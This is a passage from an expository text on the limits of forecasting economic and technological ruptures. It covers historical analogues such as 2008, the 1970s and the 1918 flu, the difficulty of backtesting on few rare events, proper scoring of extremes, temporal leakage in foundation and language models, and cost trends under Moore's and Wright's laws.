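The simplest formal method is to collect similar cases, known as a reference class, and count how they turned out. The 100 banking crises that Reinhart and Rogoff studied are an example. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* (Goodwin and Wright, 2010) reviews this and other ways of forecasting unusual events. It cites a survey in which more than 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, although only about a third of new businesses survived. An entrepreneur would have made a more accurate forecast by ignoring the details of the business and using the survival rate.

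Forecasting by counting past events requires many cases, and the more narrowly a forecaster defines the event, the fewer there are. Modern economies have had many recessions, far fewer banking crises, and almost no severe pandemics.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a way to make better use of a handful of cases. Each expert lists past situations that resemble the present one, rates how similar each is, and notes the outcome it implies. Someone else then turns these answers into a forecast, for instance by taking the outcome of the case rated most similar. This makes it harder for experts to decide on an answer first and then remember the cases that support it.

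A statistical model normally treats every past month equally. Similarity weighting gives more influence to months that resembled the present in some chosen respect z, such as the growth rate of oil prices. One common formula gives month t a weight proportional to

exp(−½·[(z(t) − z(T))/b]²)

where T is the forecast origin and b controls how strict the matching is. If b is 23 percentage points, a month in which oil prices grew 23 points faster or slower than now gets 61% of the weight of a perfect match, and a month 70 points away gets about 1%. A cruder version estimates the model only on the period that the forecaster considers similar and drops everything else.

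A forecaster can also leave the model alone and borrow its errors from an old crisis. If τ is a forecast origin in that crisis, the corrected forecast for h periods ahead is

ŷ(T + h) + [y(τ + h) − ŷ(τ + h)]

A forecaster can make an ordinary intercept correction only after the model has failed. Errors borrowed from an earlier crisis can be used before the new one appears in the data, but they carry over the earlier crisis's size and timing.

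### The financial crisis as a guide to 2020

Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, tried both adjusting forecasts using errors from an earlier crisis and estimating models on a similar period. They used data available at the end of April 2020 and eleven small models that predict quarterly output from a monthly indicator. They chose the financial crisis for comparison because it produced the most comparable shocks in recent decades and because uncertainty jumped in both episodes. They started the comparison in the third quarter of 2008 because industrial production fell by 4.4% that September and by about 5.5% in March 2020.

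The table shows their forecasts of US growth in the first quarter of 2020, as annual rates in percent, averaged across models. BEA's first estimate of the outcome was −4.8%.

| Monthly indicator | Uncorrected | With errors borrowed from 2008 | Estimated on 2008–11 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3 | −0.5 | −4.2 |
| Employment | 2.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Corporate bond spread | −0.4 | −2.9 | 1.2 |
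| Expected share price volatility | −0.3 | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| Survey of purchasing managers | 2.1 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Financial conditions index | 3.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Average distance from −4.8 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Each adjustment improved the forecast for five of the six indicators. Correcting the forecast with errors from the financial crisis made it worse for industrial production, which had been the most useful indicator in that crisis. Several models using industrial production had produced forecasts that were too low for the third quarter of 2008, so the correction raised the 2020 forecast.

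The first version of the paper is dated 6 June 2020, more than five weeks after BEA published the −4.8% figure, so Foroni and colleagues knew the outcome when they judged which correction worked best. Their forecasts for later quarters are a fairer test, and those were inaccurate.

Without correction, nearly all the models based on industrial production predicted that output would regain its pre-pandemic level during 2021. After correction with borrowed errors, the average forecast put output still below that level at the end of 2022. Output regained it in early 2021, so the correction made a roughly accurate forecast of the recovery very inaccurate. The median forecast for growth in 2021 was 2.9% without the correction and 2.1% with it, while actual growth was about 6%.

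For 2020 as a whole, whether the correction improved the forecast depends on which BEA estimate we use. The median forecast was a fall of 1.8% without the correction and 4.3% with it. BEA first estimated a fall of 3.5%, which is closer to the corrected forecast, but later revised it to about 2%, which is closer to the uncorrected one.

The timing was also wrong. Foroni and colleagues applied the same correction to the median forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which predicted growth of about 2% a year throughout 2020. The corrected figures were −7.4% for the second quarter and −4.1% for the third. Output shrank at an annual rate of more than 30% in the second quarter and then grew at a similar rate in the third. Output had kept falling for several quarters in 2008–09, so using the forecast errors from that period produced the same pattern for a recession that was almost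 over by the summer.

The correction also made the forecasts more alike. A single common pattern accounted for 65% of the variation across models and indicators before the correction, and more than 94% after it. But the slow recovery they predicted did not happen. Foroni and colleagues had noted that governments and central banks responded faster and more strongly in 2020 than in 2008, but the correction did not account for that difference.

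### The 1970s as a guide to 2021

*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) applied the same approach to US inflation, with much better results. Consumer price inflation, measured monthly at annual rates, averaged 6.93% in 2021. Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89% over that year's four rounds, even though forecasters in the later rounds could draw on several months of actual figures.

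The basic model predicts each month's inflation from the previous month's inflation and forecast error:

y(t) = α + ρ·y(t − 1) + e(t) + θ·e(t − 1)

Its forecasts drift towards a long-run mean of α/(1 − ρ). That mean is about 3.5% when estimated on data from 1960 to 2020, and about 8% when estimated on 1973 to 1980 alone. The table shows the forecasts for 2021, in percent, based on data up to December 2020, and the average size of the monthly errors, in percentage points.

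| Method | Average forecast for 2021 | Average monthly miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 3.52 | 3.5 |
| Errors borrowed from February 1978 to January 1979 | 6.83 | 2.8 |
| Average errors from 1973–80 | 5.00 | 2.6 |
| Estimated on 1973–80 only | 6.19 | 2.1 |
| Weighted by similarity of oil price growth | 7.82 | 1.9 |

The forecast that came within 0.1 points of the annual average was the least accurate month by month of the four adjusted forecasts. It was much too low in June and October and much too high in August, so its errors cancelled out in the annual average. All four methods still beat the uncorrected model on both measures. More elaborate models without the analogue did no better than the uncorrected one, and an average of five machine-learning methods predicted 3.00%.

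Stevanović also tested eight other price indices. A method based on past episodes came closest for each, but it was not always the same method. For consumer prices excluding food and energy, which rose by 5.34%, the model estimated on 1973–80 predicted 5.31%, while the oil-weighted model predicted only 2.21%. The indices tend to rise and fall together, so they aren't eight independent tests.

Stevanović reports using the 1970s as an analogue in May 2021 and producing forecasts far above any others available then. That is more impressive than a reconstruction made afterwards, although inflation had already exceeded 6% in March and April. The published test uses some information that a forecaster in December 2020 could not have had. Stevanović chose the 1978 episode partly because it resembled early 2021. The paper also treats a supply-chain pressure index as visible in December 2020, although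 the New York Fed first published it in January 2022.

The paper also tests whether people who had lived through the 1970s were quicker to expect inflation. It compares respondents over 60 with those under 40 in the New York Fed's household survey of expected inflation over the coming year. In February 2021 the median answer was 4.0% in the older group and 3.0% in the younger group. By mid-year the older group expected nearly 6%, while the younger group stayed below 5% all year. The gap had been about half a percentage point before 2020, came close to two points at its widest, and had almost vanished by 2024.

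Memory of the 1970s is a plausible explanation, but older people had also expected more inflation in the years when little came, and people who always guess high will be closer when inflation rises. That habit makes it harder to explain why the gap widened in early 2021, though the comparison doesn't control for differences between the two groups in income, spending and politics. Even the older group's expectation of 4.0% in February was well below the inflation that followed.

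Stevanović tried to isolate the effect of experience by asking two language models, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o, to forecast as economists with different careers. Given data available in January 2021, the economist who remembered the 1970s predicted 3.87% on average, while the one whose career began in the mid-2000s predicted 2.42%. With data available in October, the gap shrank from 1.45 points to 0.38.

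Both models were trained on text written after 2021, so their forecasts are not evidence of foresight. Stevanović argues that this leakage raises both economists' forecasts equally and so does not affect the gap between them. The effect might not be equal, because the instructions for the experienced economist mention the oil embargo and stagflation, which also feature in many later articles about 2021. The experiment shows that a model forecasts higher inflation when told to remember the 1970s, but this is weak evidence about how people form their expectations.

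### The 1918 influenza as an upper bound

A past crisis can also suggest a limit on how bad the next one might get. In *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020) proposed the 1918–20 influenza as a plausible upper bound for the deaths and economic damage from Covid-19. They estimated that the influenza killed 40 million people, or 2.1% of the world's population. The same share of the 2020 population would be about 150 million people.

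To separate the effects of the flu from those of the First World War, they compared 42 countries from 1901 to 1929. Their simplest estimate for annual growth in output per person was

growth = 2.0% − 3.0·(flu death rate) − 17.9·(combat death rate)

with both death rates as percentages of the population. A flu death rate of 2.1% therefore reduces output by about 6%. A similar calculation for consumer spending gives 8%.

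Deaths stayed well below the bound. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, within the 6% bound, but output fell by about 10% in Britain and 9% in Italy. The 6% was not a firm ceiling, because the standard error of the flu coefficient gives a 95% interval for the loss of about 1% to 11.5%.

The relationship between deaths and output failed much more clearly. About 350,000 Americans, or 0.1% of the population, had died of Covid-19 by the end of 2020. From that death rate, the equation predicts an output loss of about 0.3%. Output that year was actually about 4% below what CBO had projected in January. Influenza in 1918 killed relatively more young adults than Covid-19 did, so the same death rate from Covid-19 should have done even less economic damage.

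The equation could not account for governments closing businesses and people staying at home, because nothing on that scale had happened in 1918. Barro and colleagues saw this at the time, and wrote that countries were in effect lowering output on purpose to slow the virus. They also could not say how long the damage would last, since their estimates were compatible with either a full recovery or a permanent loss. *Macroeconomics of the Great Influenza Pandemic, 1918–1920* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2022), a later version of the paper, reports the same losses of 6% and 8%, but its abstract no longer presents them as bounds for Covid-19.

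### Can a forecaster find an analogue for anything?

The main objection to analogues is that there are too many to choose from. Suppose a forecaster has 20 past crises and ten features on which to compare them, such as the cause, the level of debt and the rate of inflation. There are 1,023 ways to choose which features count, and different choices will often make different crises the closest match. A forecaster can probably find a respectable precedent for whatever recovery they already expect, whether slow or fast.

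Forecasters who agree on the right decade can still get different results depending on which years they use. When Stevanović borrowed errors from forecasts made in 1974 and 1975, the model predicted falling prices for 2021, because inflation had dropped in the recession after the first oil shock. Errors from forecasts made between September 1977 and April 1979 gave inflation of 6% to 8%. Estimating the model on part of the 1970s was less sensitive to the dates, and 34 of the 56 periods tried gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. The 1918 pandemic leaves just as much room for choice. US output per person fell by 12% between 1918 and 1921, but Barro and colleagues attribute only about 1.5 points of that to influenza, so a forecaster could cite either figure as the American precedent.

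Forecasters can limit this freedom by fixing the cases and the matching rule before they know the outcome, then applying the same rule to other episodes. Stevanović did something like this for 1979, using the first oil shock as the analogue. Inflation that year averaged 12.45%. The uncorrected model predicted 8.00%, and correcting it with the errors from 1973 raised the forecast to 12.92%. Weighting by oil prices, the most automatic method, had given the smallest monthly errors in 2021. For 1979 it made the forecast worse, lowering it from 8.00% to 7.71%, because oil prices were not yet rising fast in December 1978.

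Inflation was high in both 1979 and 2021, so neither year could expose a false prediction of high inflation. A fuller test would include years such as 2008, when oil prices reached a record in July and inflation then collapsed.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a fixed procedure helps. Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts collaborate made no difference.

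The gain from 32% to 46% is substantial, but more than half the forecasts were still wrong, and eight conflicts is a small sample. The 60% figure may partly reflect the experts' experience, since people who know several similar conflicts at first hand might have forecast better under any procedure. The procedure also lets experts choose their own analogies and mainly restricts how they use them.

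Goodwin and Wright describe a second success, in which a database showed forecasters the past sales promotions most similar to a planned one and helped them adjust for the differences. They doubt that such results carry over to rare events. A retailer runs promotions often and soon learns which features matter. Foroni and colleagues could not test their correction on the financial crisis, because the only earlier candidate was the Great Depression, and they judged the economy of the 1930s too different.

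Goodwin and Wright add that any choice of similar cases depends on a theory of what causes the outcome, and that theory may be wrong. Concentrating on past cases may also distract forecasters from events that have no precedent. They found serious weaknesses in every forecasting method they reviewed, including expert judgement and prediction markets. They recommend protecting an organisation against harmful events it can't foresee, or having people argue systematically against its assumptions.

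## When does a backtest stop being informative?

A shortage of past cases limits backtests as much as it limits analogues. Suppose a method forecasts well through both 2008 and 2020 but fails in an unknown share p of all ruptures. If ruptures are independent, the chance of two successes is (1 − p)², which is 5% when p is 0.78. Two successes therefore rule out only failure rates above 78% at the 95% confidence level.

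### Too few ruptures

The table extends the calculation to longer records without a failure.

| Ruptures survived | Highest failure rate not ruled out at the 95% level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Few economic series have even five ruptures on the scale of 2008 in their reliable history, so a backtest gives little information about how often trend extrapolation fails after one. For example, extending the pre-crisis trend of US output failed after 2008 but worked for several years after 2020. With one failure in two attempts, the standard 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 1% to 99%.

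Comparisons between methods have the same problem. A method that is exactly as good as its benchmark still has a one in four chance of beating it in both of two ruptures. Five wins out of five would be more convincing, since the chance of that by luck alone is only one in 32. But if 20 such methods are tested and their results are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them wins all five.

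A sample may also contain no ruptures. If ruptures arrive at random, once every 40 years on average, the chance of seeing none in T years is exp(−T/40), which is 61% for a 20-year sample. A sample would need to cover about 120 years to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Twenty years without a rupture are compatible, at the 95% level, with ruptures as often as once every seven years. The Great Moderation, which forecasters relied on before 2008, lasted only slightly more than 20 years.

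An obvious way to get more cases is to look at more countries, but countries hit by the same shock are not separate tests. If the forecast errors of any two countries have a correlation of ρ, the average error across n countries is only as precise as an average over

n / [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the 62 national recessions of 2008 and 2009 would count as just under two. Adding more countries would never raise the figure above two, because the formula approaches 1/ρ. Large groups of countries are still useful for studying why some suffer more than others from the same shock, but they reveal little about how a method would cope with a different one.

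### The forecaster's dilemma

People care most about forecasts of disasters, but scoring forecasters only on disasters is a mistake because it rewards those who always predict one. Suppose there are recessions in four of 40 years. A careful forecaster gives a 50% chance of recession in six of the years, three of which turn out to be recessions, and a 3% chance in the other 34, which include the fourth. A doomsayer gives a 90% chance every year, and so scores better on the four recessions despite being badly wrong in the other 36 years.

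The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the four recession years, the doomsayer averages 0.01, far better than the careful forecaster's 0.42. But over all 40 years, the doomsayer averages 0.73 and the careful forecaster 0.06.

The dilemma in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) is that a careful forecaster will look incompetent after almost every disaster. The paper demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of noise and a predictable part that accounts for a third of the variance. One forecaster knows the predictable part exactly, a second always forecasts the long-run average, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 standard deviations to the first forecaster's figure.

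| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

When a backtest counts only the highest outcomes, the forecaster who makes the most extreme predictions scores best. This effect disappears if most of the variation is predictable, because a good forecaster can then predict the extremes too. Recessions a year ahead are much closer to unpredictable than to predictable.

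The same thing happened with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US output growth from 1985 to mid-2011. An autoregression whose coefficients and volatility could drift over time did best over all quarters, but a plain autoregression did best when they kept only the weakest tenth. When they kept only the highest tenth of quarters for inflation, implausibly, all four models looked worse at forecasting the current quarter than at forecasting a year ahead.

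Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists and found that forecasters who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. An economist who becomes famous for predicting one crash may therefore be a poor choice for the next forecast.

The dilemma also affects some of the evidence on recessions. The average error of nearly six points that An and colleagues found covers only recession years, and even an ideal forecaster would look bad on that measure. In the simulation, when the outcome is two standard deviations above average, the best possible forecast averages only 0.67. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the general point that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation, even if the forecasts are well calibrated. The case against recession forecasters still holds because it doesn't rest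 on that average alone. The probabilities in the Survey of Professional Forecasters did badly four quarters ahead even when researchers scored every quarter, including calm ones.

One remedy is to sort by the forecast, for instance by checking how often a recession followed when a forecaster put the chance above 40%. Another is a threshold-weighted score, which emphasises extreme outcomes without discarding the calm years:

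∫ w(z)·[F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the actual outcome y was z or lower and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) selects the values of interest, so for recessions it could be 1 for growth below zero and 0 above. In effect, the formula adds up Brier scores for "growth below zero", "growth below −1%" and so on. A forecaster who gives these events high probabilities in a good year gets a worse score, so constant pessimism is no longer a winning strategy. The last column of the simulation table uses a score of this kind, focused on the highest 5% of outcomes, and the extremist ranks last by a wide margin.

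Over a quiet period, however, this remedy rewards forecasters for dismissing disasters. If no outcome in a threshold-weighted backtest falls in the region of interest, the best score goes to whoever gave that region the lowest probability. In simulations of 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution, Lerch and colleagues found that the test increasingly favoured a forecast whose tail was too thin as they moved the threshold further out. Weighted scores were also no better in general than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts was better.

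### Tails that no score can detect

More data would help with most of these problems, but heavy tails remain difficult even in large samples. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) that two forecasts can differ enormously on the most extreme outcomes and still get almost the same expected score. This holds for every proper score, meaning one that gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs.

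The reason is easiest to see with a mixture. Suppose G is the true distribution of outcomes and H has a much heavier tail. A forecaster mixes in a small share ε of H:

F = (1 − ε)·G + ε·H

Far enough out, the mixture F has a tail as heavy as H's, but with probabilities smaller by the factor ε. Yet under the score in the previous formula, with equal weights everywhere, F's expected score is worse than the true distribution's by only ε² times the penalty for forecasting H outright. If ε is 0.1%, that is a millionth of the penalty. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) shows that adding weights doesn't solve the problem, because a forecast with the wrong tail can still score almost as well as the true distribution.

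*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) argues that this objection is not specific to scoring extremes, because it applies equally to an ordinary quantity such as the variance. Adding a component with a small enough probability ε can give a distribution any variance while barely changing its score. If n is the number of observations and n·ε is small, the sample will probably contain nothing from the rare component, and no method can then distinguish the distribution that includes it from the one that doesn't. With 100 observations and an ε of 0.1%, the chance of seeing nothing from it is about 90%.

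On either view, a forecaster who wants to say anything about ruptures larger than those on record has to assume some mathematical link between the moderate outcomes in the data and the extreme ones outside it. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes a separate way to check whether forecasts of extreme events are reliable, which is useful because a score only ranks one forecast against another. That check also needs some extreme events in the data.

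### Models trained on the crisis

Leakage from revised data and from hindsight in a model's design is fairly manageable. Pretrained models are harder to test because they already contain information from after the forecast date.

Time-series foundation models are neural networks trained on huge collections of series from many fields, such as electricity use, web traffic and retail sales. They can forecast a new series from its history without further training. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) tested six of them on 120 monthly US series, with forecasts from 1985 onwards. Three beat a simple autoregression often enough to be competitive, and before the pandemic these three did about as well as established econometric models. From 2020 to 2022 the foundation models did relatively better, but their training data included the pandemic,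 and some of the models had trained on many of the series in the test.

Carriero and colleagues could not remove this advantage from the foundation models, so they gave it to two econometric models, a vector autoregression and a factor model. They re-estimated both on all the data up to December 2022 and then "forecast" 1985 to 2019 again. Both models now beat the simple autoregression for most series and were clearly better than the foundation models. Any model looks good on data used to fit it, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the foundation models gained from leakage. It does show that hindsight can improve forecasts by more than the differences such tests usually find between methods.

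For housing, TimesFM, Google's foundation model, had a typical error twelve months ahead of only about 56% of the autoregression's, largely because its forecasts seemed to anticipate the collapse of 2007–09. TimesFM's listed training data do not include the main database that Carriero and colleagues used for the test, but they do include Google search trends, which may well have reflected the housing crash.

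Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, describe indirect leakage, in which a model learns about the test period from related series. For example, a model trained on the German share index through the Covid-19 crash can reproduce the shape of the crash when forecasting the US index over the same weeks, even without any US data from that period. The tester therefore has to hold back the whole period for every related series, not just the test series.

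Direct leakage is also hard to avoid. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 published models and found 401 datasets, of which only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. Datasets also circulate under different names. One well-known collection contains both an Australian electricity dataset and a subset of the same data with its values divided by 1,000.

Some of the newest models may be less exposed. Amazon trained Chronos-2 largely on synthetic data, and the model had the lowest median error at every horizon in the comparison with its predecessor and the econometric models. Carriero and colleagues take this as a sign of real progress, but Amazon built Chronos-2 long after 2008 and 2020.

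Language models raise the same problem. A researcher might ask one to imagine that it is September 2007 and estimate the chance of a recession, but the model's training text includes thousands of accounts of the crisis. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. The paper's method instead splits the model's reasoning into separate claims and keeps only those it can verify were known by the forecast date. *OracleProto* (2026) adds that a model may contain information from after its published training cutoff, the date at which its training data supposedly end.

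Backtest questions can reveal what happened after their supposed date, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains. A tester who writes questions from later news reports will write few about a company that has since closed, so a question about a company suggests that it survived. A question dated 2007 about whether Lehman Brothers will survive similarly hints at its collapse. Date limits on web searches don't fully prevent such leaks either. In one example, a search that should have excluded later material returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

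Testers often check for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. They scored five leading language models only on questions whose answers came at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised them. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, which testers would usually take as a sign of leakage. The likely reason is that a model legitimately knows more about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later.

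They also worked out where leakage would matter most. Let b be the squared error of an honest forecast, and suppose leaked information moves the forecast a share w of the way to the correct answer. The squared error then falls by

b·w·(2 − w)

If a model without leakage would have given a 10% chance to a recession that then happened, its squared error, b, is 0.81. Leakage that moves the forecast halfway to the truth raises it to 55% and removes 75% of that error. If the forecast without leakage was already 95% and correct, leakage can barely improve it. Leakage therefore inflates scores most for outcomes that surprised people and that the training data covered heavily, and 2008 and 2020 fit both descriptions very well.

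Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks. One looks for an abrupt jump in errors at the training cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers stop there. The other compares the model with one whose training ended before the events being forecast. Both checks detected leakage that Zhang and Stadie had planted in test models. In leading models, they found one sign of leakage, but no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that the usual check would have flagged.

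That is reassuring for questions near the cutoff, but not for a test on 2008. The first check measures leakage only around the cutoff unless the tester adds further assumptions. The second would need a comparison model trained only on text from before the crisis, and such a model would be too outdated to stand in for a modern one. Live forecasts, such as those in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, avoid leakage, but if ruptures come once in 40 years, a live test may take decades to include one.

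### When accuracy comes and goes

Even a clean backtest with plenty of data can mislead if it averages over periods in which different methods did best. Rossi argues against looking for breaks in a model's parameters and testing each period separately, because parameter breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance.

A simple model shows why. Suppose

y(t) = β·x(t − 1) + noise

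and compare a forecaster who always knows β with one who ignores x and predicts zero. The second forecaster's mean squared error is larger by β² times the variance of x. If β doubles from 1 to 2 while the variance of x drops from 4 to 1, the gap is 4 both before and after, so a large parameter break has left the two forecasters' relative accuracy unchanged. If β stays at 1 while the variance of x rises from 1 to 4, the gap grows from 1 to 4 with no parameter break at all.

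Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi therefore designed tests that look directly at the forecast errors. Their fluctuation test takes the difference between two methods' squared errors, d, and averages it over a moving window of m periods. At each date t it computes

√m · (average of d in the window around t) / s

where s is an estimate of how variable d is, allowing for any correlation over time. The test then takes the largest absolute value over all dates. The critical value is higher than for an ordinary test because searching many windows makes it easier to find a large value by chance.

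Rossi applies the fluctuation test to the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. Over the whole period since 1973, a forecast based on the two countries' interest rates had a slightly larger average error than a forecast of no change. The test shows that the interest-rate forecast was significantly better in the mid-1980s, then lost its advantage. A related test assumes one large reversal at an unknown date and estimates when it happened, so it suits a rupture better than gradual change.

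Averages can hide bias. The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too low in the 1970s and then too high for about two decades. A standard test over the whole period finds no evidence of bias (p = 0.81) because the two errors cancel out. A version of the test that uses a moving window clearly rejects the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

The forecast-breakdown test checks whether a single method has become less accurate than its past fit implied. Giacomini and Rossi define a forecast's "surprise loss" as its squared error minus the model's average squared error on the data used to fit it. The test checks whether these losses average significantly more than zero. Forecast breakdown in this sense is close to what Clements, Hendry and Castle mean by forecast failure.

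These tests help describe the past, but they are a poor guide to which method to use next. A long window dilutes a short rupture, since two bad quarters are only a twentieth of a ten-year window, and a short window contains too little data to support firm conclusions. Rossi also warns that searching through many predictors can turn up one that succeeded for a while by chance. In research she reviews, the predictors that would have helped in the 2008 crisis were not the ones that worked in normal times, so a forecaster who had chosen the best method from the calm years would probably have chosen the wrong one for the crisis.

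### What one rupture can settle

A single rupture can refute a strong claim even though it can't establish a failure rate. If errors in the New York Fed's unemployment forecasts followed a normal curve, the chance of a miss as large as the one in the Great Recession in twenty years of quarterly forecasts would be about one in six million, so that version of the normal curve must be wrong. Under the heavier-tailed t distribution, the chance is roughly 29%, so one such miss is no evidence against it.

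Ordinary 95% intervals need more care to judge because of the forecaster's dilemma. Perfectly calibrated 95% intervals miss one outcome in 20, and those misses will naturally include the ruptures, so a tester who looks only at ruptures will find that nearly all intervals were too narrow. A fair test counts misses over the whole record and checks whether they cluster. The Covid-19 Forecast Hub model with only 31% coverage for deaths fails that test, because the figure covers both calm and turbulent weeks and bad luck in any one wave can't explain it.

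Backtests are also fairly good at measuring how fast a method recovers. A tester can calculate how long a method needs to adjust to a lasting drop, but needs historical data to learn how often drops last. For a fair test, the tester should choose the starting points by a rule a forecaster could have followed at the time, such as "every quarter after an error three times the usual size". The sample will then include brief outliers as well as lasting breaks, so the test will also count the errors a fast-adapting method makes when it mistakes an outlier for a break.

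Two cases are enough to refute some broad claims about trends. The US economy did not return to its old trend after 2008, so economies don't always recover their old trend. The US record after 2020 shows that an old trend can still be useful after a large shock.

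## How often do technology and growth trends speed up abruptly?

The crises of 2008 and 2020 pushed output below its trend, but a trend forecast can also fail because progress speeds up. Technology is a good place to look for such speedups because researchers have collected cost and performance records for dozens of technologies. They can therefore test extrapolation on far more series than national output provides.

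### Cost forecasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a generalised version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They treated the logarithm of a technology's inflation-adjusted cost as a random walk with drift and estimated the drift from the last m yearly changes. If the model is right and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K, the mean squared error at a horizon of h years, as a multiple of the estimated K², is

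(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (h + h²/m)

The h in the second bracket comes from accumulating future shocks. The h²/m term comes from error in estimating the slope, and it exceeds the h term once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. The first fraction adjusts for estimating K from only a few observations.

The formula is the same for every technology, so Farmer and Lafond could pool errors from products as different as milk and memory chips. They kept the 53 of 66 technologies whose costs had fallen significantly. They made forecasts from every possible past year, using only the five yearly changes leading up to it, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

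The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ for the share of each shock that carries over into the following year, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. However, they chose that value to fit these errors, and estimates from the technologies' own histories were nearer 0.25, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

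The correlation matters a lot for individual forecasts. Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and their price had fallen about 10% a year since 1980. With Farmer and Lafond's estimates, the median forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. They put the chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Without the correlation, that chance would be about 1%.

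Some of the 53 series contain clear breaks in trend, which add to the measured errors even though Farmer and Lafond did not model them. Farmer and Lafond concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They also found little sign of heavy tails in the errors. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress was, if anything, slightly slower than forecast.

The sample is more favorable to extrapolation than it looks. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. This criterion excluded nuclear power, whose costs rose. Of the remaining 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the 1973 oil shock made petrochemicals more expensive. Most of the series therefore provide no evidence about 2008.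 The test for heavy tails is also weak at long horizons, because simulated series with heavy-tailed shocks had nearly the same long-run errors as series without them.

### Moore's law, Wright's law and the experts

Moore's law makes cost depend only on time. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft, makes it depend on experience:

cost = a · (cumulative production)^(−w)

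Under Wright's law, if w is 0.32, the cost falls by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles. A sudden surge in production should therefore make costs fall faster under Wright's law, but make no difference under Moore's.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six laws for predicting technological progress on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law did nearly as well. The square root of the typical logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 for each additional year forecast ahead. One law that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the paper dropped it from the final comparison.

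Wright's and Moore's laws did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially, in which case they predict the same path. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later test, found that when one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction. Production rarely fell much in the data Nagy and colleagues used, so their results are of little help in choosing between the laws when production suddenly changes.

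Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested both laws against expert opinion. For six energy technologies with existing expert surveys, they extrapolated costs as if from various past years and compared both kinds of forecast with actual costs in 2019. The ranges from the extrapolations contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

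But both methods underestimated progress. The median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the research centre CMCC. Meng and colleagues think policy and market forces probably caused this by driving a structural change across the energy sector. If so, the five misses are closer to one event than to five separate ones, like the national recessions of 2008 and 2009. The longest forecasts also covered only ten years.

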